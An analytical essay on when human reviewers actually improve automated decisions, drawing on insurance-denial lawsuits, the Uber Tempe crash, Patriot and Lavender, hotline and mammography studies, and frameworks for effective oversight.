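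According to Potter, people appealed about 12% of denials across Medicare Advantage in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed roughly 10% of all denials, but nobody tested the 88% that went unappealed. These figures alone are consistent with anywhere from about 10% to 98% of denials being wrong. An insurer could narrow that range by having independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials.

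### Lawsuits and new laws

Patients and their families are suing both companies, and neither case has reached trial. The central question in the UnitedHealth case is whether people made the decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the surviving claims concern breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The company maintains that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and an Optum spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said the suit "has no merit".

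The March 2026 order leaves that dispute for later but gives the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence that could settle it. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how the tool works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. It does not have to hand over the source code or data. That division seems sensible because inspecting the model would not reveal what happened to employees who disagreed with it.

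*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a similar suit.

The Cigna case is on much the same timetable. In March 2025 a judge let part of it proceed, but found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to support their claims for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge allowed them to amend those claims. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides proposed arguing class status from October 2026 to March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027.

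California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It lets insurers use AI to review care, but only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The AI must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgment.

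SB 1120's rule that a doctor must decide would not have stopped Cigna from denying claims in batches, because its doctors already signed every denial. The law's requirement to consider the individual patient is stronger, since a doctor who never opens the file can hardly meet it. But California already required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly when Cigna was issuing those denials. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that reviewers must catch, so regulators will still have to find out what happens before the doctor signs. It also covers only plans that California regulates, and Medicare Advantage falls mainly under federal rules.

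Those federal rules have changed too, and since January 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and providers in several states were worried because insurers often stopped paying on the discharge date nH Predict had estimated.

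### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The car acted without waiting for approval, so Vasquez was "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it lost track of where she had been heading. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before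 emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the car sounded its warning only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

No one can respond to a warning in a fifth of a second, so Vasquez had to rely on watching the road. A driver watching it would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez was looking down, and the investigators found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

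Vasquez could have overridden the car just by touching the brake, but it was hard to stay ready to do so. Uber had put two people in each test car until late 2017, then cut the number to one. The second person's main job was to record what the system did, but a colleague in the next seat would also notice someone looking at a phone. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators, weak risk assessment and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

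### Patriot and Lavender

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it misidentified two coalition aircraft, and its crews shot them down, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system needed a person's approval to fire, and the person confirmed a target the system had misidentified.

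The British inquiry into one of the incidents, the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado, found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what their screen showed as a threat. If they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous because they believed a missile was coming towards them. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgment. The inquiry also found that the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

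The American navy takes the opposite approach with AEGIS, a similar system, and trains its crews to question the system's output. That has not prevented disaster either. In 1988 AEGIS correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, mistakenly reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

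The facts about Lavender, an Israeli system, are disputed, whereas those about Patriot come from official inquiries. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, yet officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

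The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. No public investigation has established which account is right.

If the officers' account is accurate, giving them a minute instead of 20 seconds would have changed little, because they were checking only that the target was male. That check catches a mistake only when the system has marked a woman, so a man wrongly identified as a militant would pass every time. Experiments show that time pressure can make people rely more on a machine, but here what the officers checked would have mattered more than how long they had.

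### A cancelled alarm at a school

A more recent case shows that a reviewer can catch an error and still not prevent its consequences. In October 2025, BBC News reported, an AI system that scans security camera footage for guns flagged Taki Allen, a student holding a crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, saw no gun and cancelled it. The principal didn't realise they had cancelled it and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers then handcuffed and searched Allen.

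Omnilert, which makes the system, said the process had worked as intended, because the software is meant to flag possible threats for people to check. By that standard the reviewers did well, and this case would have counted as a success in a test of their catch rate. But the principal could act on the alert without waiting for their decision. A correction has to reach everyone who might act on the original output, and measuring only the reviewers' decisions will miss the cases where it doesn't.

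### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can end up absorbing the blame, even if they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, whose crew stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot switched off. Much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although, as Kahn and colleagues describe, a flood of alerts had made it very hard for them to tell what was happening.

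The idea is that the person had little control but got most of the blame anyway, and these two claims can be checked separately.

| Nearest person | Control over the outcome | Who faced consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors | Formally complete, but they did not see the files | Cigna is the defendant, though the doctors' names were on the letters |
| naviHealth's case managers | Could recommend more care but not approve it | UnitedHealth and naviHealth are the defendants; one manager says she lost her job over targets and late paperwork |
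| Uber's test driver | Could brake at any time, but had no useful warning | The driver was convicted; Uber settled with relatives and faced no criminal charge |
| Patriot crews | Could hold fire, with about a minute to decide in the Tornado case | An official review faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software |

The Tempe crash comes closest to fitting Elish's idea. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Only Vasquez received a criminal penalty, although the safety board had also found serious failings at Uber. But she had a working brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, which is more control than Elish's idea suggests. It is fairer to say that Uber gave her a job people are known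 to do badly, and that she could have done it better.

The Patriot case does not fit Elish's idea well, because the American review blamed the way the army had set up and run the system. The public may not always blame the nearest person, either. Kahn and colleagues note that Americans usually hold drivers responsible for crashes but often blame the software when a car was partly driving itself. They think this can go too far and obscure the driver's misuse. The British Post Office scandal, which they also describe, fits Elish's idea much better, even though it involved neither AI nor a reviewer. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices, while others accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

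In the insurance cases, the companies are the defendants, but having human reviewers still gives them some protection. UnitedHealth responds to the charge that an algorithm cut off patients' care by saying that medical directors make every adverse decision. The company can use this defence whether or not the directors read the files, and without anyone blaming them. The mock juries were similarly more lenient with a radiologist who had read the scan twice.

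Elish's idea concerns blame after something goes wrong. Staff at naviHealth say they faced the threat of discipline earlier, when they tried to give patients more days than the algorithm predicted. A case manager in that position has a good reason to agree with the algorithm.

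## When does a human reviewer improve on the machine alone?

A case manager who always agrees with the algorithm leaves its errors as they were. Reviewers who sometimes disagree reduce the number of errors only if they correct more than they introduce. In the notation of the error formula, that means

**pq > (1 − p)r**

where p is the machine's error rate, q the catch rate and r the wrongful-override rate. The catch rate therefore has to exceed r(1 − p)/p. The table shows what this requires of a reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of the machine's correct outputs.

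| Machine's error rate | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 199% |

In the last row, review can only add errors, because breaking even would require catching more than 100% of the machine's errors. In 10,000 cases the machine makes 50 errors, and the reviewer wrongly changes about 100 correct outputs. Even catching all 50 would leave about twice as many errors as the machine makes alone. A reviewer who wrongly changes only 1% of correct outputs is fairly careful. The veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of dogs got 4% to 6% of findings wrong when the AI had them right, even on findings where radiologists usually agree.

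When only two answers are possible, every override either corrects an error or creates one. Review then reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right.

Like the error formula, the condition counts all errors equally, even though some do more harm than others. Suppose a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary recall, and the reviewer in the last row catches 30 of the 50 errors and adds 100. If the 30 are missed cancers and the 100 are unnecessary recalls, the review prevents three times as much harm as it causes. If the 30 are unnecessary recalls and the 100 are missed cancers, it causes far more harm than it prevents.

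The condition also uses averages, but q, r and the machine's error rate all vary between cases. A reviewer may have information the model lacks, such as what a caller said on the phone, which raises q and lowers r in cases where that information is relevant. Review can therefore do harm overall and still improve decisions in some identifiable group of cases.

### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper measured differences using Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

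People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

One experiment shows that adding a human reviewer can make decisions either less or more accurate than the AI's alone. It used two tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. When classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI was wrong on 27% of the photographs and the final error rate was 10%, people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

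Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They may be right, but the break-even condition predicts some of the pattern without that assumption. A better machine makes fewer errors, so the reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to overrule a correct recommendation.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, read and summarise experiments on generative AI, covering 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because the others did not test the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The human checks on the agents' work were small. Still, two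 almost entirely separate sets of studies gave the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies in 2025. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in this review, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

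Improvement is still possible. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and people using AI scored higher than they did on their own, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

### Reviewers who trust the machine too little

Rejecting good advice reduces accuracy more as the machine gets better. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, gave five cardiologists 200 heart scans. Half came from patients with a severe narrowing of the aortic valve, and the AI flagged all of these. The cardiologists recognised 79.4% of the severe cases without the AI. With it they recognised 83.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and still missed about one in six of the cases the AI had correctly flagged.

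Copying the AI would also have meant wrongly flagging 18 of the 100 other patients, all 18 of whom had moderate disease. The researchers had developed the system themselves, and five readers from one hospital are weak evidence about cardiologists in general.

A larger experiment found something similar with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that an AI model outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the experiment, blames automation neglect, or giving the machine's output less weight than it deserves.

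Algorithm aversion is one explanation for such behaviour. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that it gets worse when people see a tool repeat a mistake, and that giving them some control over the output can reduce it. Researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, such as predicting which defendants will miss court, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. They have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where there is already a right answer to find. The cardiologists and radiologists are exceptions, since they were diagnosing and still used the AI too little.

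### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool to help them decide whether to send someone to investigate each call about possible abuse or neglect. The tool used county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labelled some of the riskiest calls "mandatory", which meant staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop them.

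The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the inputs, often turning them into zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen, using calls up to December 2017.

Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. They sent almost 60% of calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 for investigation when the true score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. The visits supported their judgment, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

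Staff did less well when scores were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls with that label, which is only modest evidence that they could tell wrong labels from correct ones. Some decisions not to investigate may have been sensible even when the score was right, because a risk score leaves out things such as a recent investigation of the same family.

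Unlike someone who only approves summaries, the staff heard the call and could open the county's records, which held the correct data even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

This was a favourable test because a person could see the machine's mistake by looking at the source. Many of the errors were also small. The test is weaker evidence of whether staff would notice a model that read the right data but weighted it wrongly. But real systems do have faults like the one tested, and here reviewers limited the damage even when overriding took extra effort.

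### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the AI's output to help interpret the images.

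About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, which works out to 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial reported.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

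Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next appointment, so they include cancers that the readers missed. HealthDay (2026) reports that the interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support in the trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse, and it did. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the reduction was not statistically significant. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

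MASAI is the best evidence so far that a well-designed combination of people and AI can beat people alone in routine care. It can't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. People may therefore add little to detection and more by dismissing false alarms, as reviewers in the Scottish screening service did about 1,290 times.

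### Leaving the confident cases to the machine

In MASAI, a person still read every mammogram. Agarwal and colleagues asked which cases need a person at all. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. An AI based on GPT-4o, without internet access, gave the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

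In the first stage, 1,501 people each checked 30 statements, always seeing the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but how they compared with the AI depended heavily on how certain it was. When it gave a probability of 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%.

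This suggested a policy of selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest. The researchers tested this policy and several alternatives on 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% |
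| AI when confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 74.9% |

Selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, beat both the AI alone and people who saw the AI's assessment of every statement. Almost all of the gain came from this division of work. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain cases made no significant difference, as one might expect, since an uncertain assessment gives them little information.

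The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own judgment would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points. If that is right, telling such reviewers that the machine is reliable will achieve little. Professionals may differ, because an earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and other colleagues found the opposite.

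The August 2026 revision of the paper includes results for a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models of mid-2026. It classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Having people decide every statement with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

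These last figures are predictions that assume people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. The answer key also has mistakes. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's supposed errors, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database. If that small sample is typical, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and people may have even less to add.

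The participants were members of the public, so professional fact-checkers might outperform the AI on more of the statements. That would change the threshold but not the method for finding it.

### The case for each arrangement

The best argument for having a person review every case is that a machine can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Allegheny's tool computed its scores from corrupted inputs, and a confidence measure computed from the same inputs could easily have been wrong too. If a hotline had sent people only the uncertain calls, they might never have reviewed the ones that got the lowest scores because of the fault. Machines can also perform worse when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British screening sites ran Google's mammography AI on live cases, the data differed enough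 from the earlier test data that the system's threshold needed recalibrating.

People also make different mistakes from machines. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. This is a good reason to collect a human opinion on every case, but a weaker reason to let one person overrule the machine, because the study combined separate answers. Some reasons for human review have nothing to do with accuracy, such as a person's claim to have someone answer for a decision.

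Supporters of selective review can accept much of this and reply that attention is limited. If a reviewer with 360 cases a day sees only the doubtful ones, they have more time for each and meet errors more often, and both should raise the share of errors they catch. Reviewers also can't wrongly override the machine's correct, confident outputs. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results than those that didn't, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference. Rajpurkar proposes the same division for radiology, with AI reading the cases it is confident about. But under selective review, no one checks the errors the machine makes with confidence.

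In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued against routine review because, once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the essay, which relies partly on the 2024 meta-analysis. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In a trial of insulin dosing, patients whose doses were adjusted by AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some areas of medicine by 2030.

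With a gap as wide as 60% to 15.9%, a doctor's veto would probably lose far more correct diagnoses than it gained. In the trial of GPT-4 as a first or second opinion, the AI had already done slightly better than the doctors who used it, and models have improved since. But Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that doctors still match or beat AI on some diagnoses. One of the four authors runs a health-technology company and another has investments in OpenAI. Their argument is strongest for narrow tasks with a measurable result, such as insulin dosing, where a bad decision soon shows up in the patient's blood sugar.

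### What would decide between them

Each arrangement can be the best under some conditions. Suppose a machine is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases and marks 1,000 cases as uncertain. The table shows the final number of errors under three sets of invented conditions.

| Conditions | Review every case | Review uncertain cases | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 60% and wrongly changes 1%; uncertain cases contain 150 of the errors | 178 | 119 | 200 |
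| Reviewer has separate records, catches 80% and wrongly changes 0.2%; uncertain cases contain 150 of the errors | 60 | 82 | 200 |
| Reviewer catches 60% and wrongly changes 3%; uncertain cases contain 20 of the errors | 374 | 217 | 200 |

The machine's overall error rate is 2% in every row, so that rate alone is not enough to choose a review policy. Selective review works best in the first row because the machine's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. In the second row, the reviewer can look something up, as the hotline staff could, and rarely spoils a correct output, so even the confident cases are worth checking. In the third row, the uncertain cases are no more likely to be wrong than the others, and the reviewer is too quick to disagree with the machine.

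An organisation therefore needs to know which kinds of cases the machine gets wrong, what information its reviewers have that the machine lacks, and how often reviewers are right when they override it.

The best choice can depend on the relative costs of the two kinds of error. In the first row, reviewing every case catches 30 more errors than reviewing only the uncertain ones, but it also changes about 90 more correct outputs to wrong ones. If a lender's reviewers catch bad loans but wrongly refuse good ones, the lender should stay with selective review when it thinks a bad loan is twice as costly as a wrongly refused one. If it thinks a bad loan is four times as costly, it should review everything, provided the benefit exceeds the cost of the extra reviewing time.

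The need for a reviewer also depends on how soon a mistake comes to light and whether anyone can undo it. A spam filter that starts to fail will annoy its users within hours, and they can recover the lost messages. If a hotline's tool wrongly drops a call about a child, the county may hear nothing more until the child has come to harm. A low error rate is a weaker argument for removing the hotline's reviewer, because some children would already have been harmed by the time the county learned that the rate had risen.

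## When does a person's presence count as a control?

A reviewer at the child-welfare hotline protects children only by noticing the tool's errors and having the power to act on them. To count as a control, any safeguard needs a stated error to catch, the means to catch it, and evidence that it does. A smoke alarm qualifies because it is there to detect smoke, has a sensor and a siren, and can be tested by anyone. A person who approves a machine's decisions less clearly qualifies. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe that even policymakers who deliberately put a person in the loop rarely say what they want that person to achieve.

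### Which error, and how much evidence?

Stating which error a person is meant to catch matters because someone well placed to catch one kind may be unable to see another. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat human oversight as a safety layer and judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. One of their examples is software that detects bleeding in head scans. A radiologist reading one patient's scan can correct a missed bleed but is badly placed to notice the software slowly becoming less accurate, which shows only across many patients. Someone else has to monitor the overall results. A reviewer who checked one choice at a time would also have missed the bias in the résumé-screening experiment.

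Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of success. The easiest is taking over when the machine fails, the second is spotting and correcting its errors, and the hardest is working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Most of the teams in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis did not reach the third level, but the people in them may still have caught errors.

For a reviewer to count as a control, there must be a standard for how many errors the reviewer may miss, as well as evidence that the reviewer catches some. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed.

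If the reviewers started with equally bad accusations, 93 of every 100 would have been wrong and 7 right. If they kept all 7 correct ones and 44% of the remaining accusations were wrong, they would have let through only five or six of the 93 wrong ones. They would have caught about 94% of the machine's errors, but nearly half of the people they accused would still have been innocent. The reviewed cases may have been stronger from the start, in which case the reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but that alone doesn't limit how many innocent people the agency may accuse.

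### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a reviewer needs in order to reduce risk. They argue that oversight is effective if and only if the person has all of the following:

- **Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power. One that halts a whole production line does, however reluctant people are to press it.
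- **Epistemic access** is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Suppose Ines works for a benefits agency whose system compares claimants' declared income with their employers' payroll records. When the two don't match, it drafts a letter accusing the claimant of fraud. Some employers correct a payroll record by filing it again, and the system counts the same income twice. Ines approves or cancels each letter, and her job is to catch these double counts. When all four conditions hold, she opens the payroll record, sees two filings for the same month and cancels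 the letter.

| Condition that fails | What is different | What happens to a wrongly accused claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The agency posts every letter overnight, whatever Ines decides | She cancels the letter, and it goes out anyway |
| Epistemic access | Her screen shows only the claimant's total income for the year | The total looks like undeclared income, so she approves |
| Self-control | She is in the tenth hour of her shift | She looks at both filings without taking them in, and approves |
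| Fitting intentions | The agency pays her a bonus for money recovered | She notices the double count and approves |

Real organisations have failed in similar ways. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, the pilots had controls in their hands. But, as Crootof and colleagues recount, Boeing had misled the American aviation regulator about the plane's automatic flight-control system, and the pilots' training materials did not cover it adequately.

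A person assigned to review work can even leave the review to AI. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

All four conditions are necessary, so Ines's catch rate can't exceed the share of cases in which the least reliable condition holds. For someone who approves only summaries, missing evidence sets that limit. Small failures also add up: if each condition independently fails in 10% of cases, all four hold in only 66%.

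Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If the agency hides the payroll records from Ines, it can't fairly blame her for missing a double count, although the nearest person often gets the blame anyway.

These conditions are more useful for finding out why a reviewer fails than for proving that one works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately use vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing university admissions require different things, and they leave open how much is enough. The Greek teachers could change the suggested mark and had a list of the correct answers, yet their marks still ended up well away from the fair one. If ignoring the list counts as lacking epistemic access or self-control, then nobody can tell whether the conditions held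 until they know whether the teacher caught the error, so a checklist of conditions cannot replace measuring whether reviewers catch errors.

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the presence of an ineffective reviewer can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, and governments adopt algorithms they might otherwise have rejected.

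One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a score that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld defendant Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing, and courts would have no reason to use it. He thinks the court should have resolved its doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness before letting any judge see a score.

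Human review also lets an agency describe the same algorithm in two ways. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When the public raised concerns, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Better review would not fully answer Green's objection, because some systems would be unjust even if they were accurate. If the police use face recognition to follow people they have no right to follow, a reviewer who removes every false match only makes the surveillance more accurate.

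Green would make institutions prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision would first have to justify using one at all. It should need a stronger justification the more the decision depends on judging individual circumstances and the less trustworthy the algorithm is. If people would be making decisions with the algorithm's help, the agency would test that arrangement in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. It would also need a plan for monitoring reviewers after the launch. The public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject the proposal. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology.

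Green is right that the agency should carry the burden of proof. The agency chooses the system and controls the working conditions, while a claimant who receives one of Ines's letters can't see either. A laboratory trial will miss the fatigue that sets in after months of approvals, but Green's monitoring plan could detect it.

Green's default for cases without good evidence is less convincing. Unless a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would leave the decision to people alone until tests show that the algorithm helps. That may protect claimants from a bad algorithm, but it also leaves them with whatever mistakes people were already making. His reading of the evidence is also bleak, though Sterz and colleagues cite the Allegheny hotline study as a case in which people did identify a machine's errors.

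### Reasons for a reviewer besides accuracy

Crootof and colleagues partly answer Green by listing nine roles that a person in the loop might play, only one of which is correcting the machine. The last column of the table adds the kind of evidence each role would need.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the output to individual circumstances or counter bias | The share of known errors corrected |
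| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Practice emergencies |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Whether those reasons really determined it |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as more than a set of data | Whether that person got a hearing that could change the result |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Whether the reviewer could have decided otherwise |
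| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | Presence is enough |
| Friction | Slow the system down | The delay before a decision takes effect |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Presence is enough |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Whether users can get what they need |

Evidence that reviewers catch few errors is therefore not always a reason to remove them. Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to slow high-frequency trading. Approvers would slow trading even if they never found a mistake.

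Dignity is harder to assess. In the strong version of the argument, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In a weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues suggest may be easier to accept, a person helps by doing something a machine doesn't do, such as considering an individual's circumstances or letting them contest the decision. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust the treatment if a risk calculator has treated a blood transfusion as an option.

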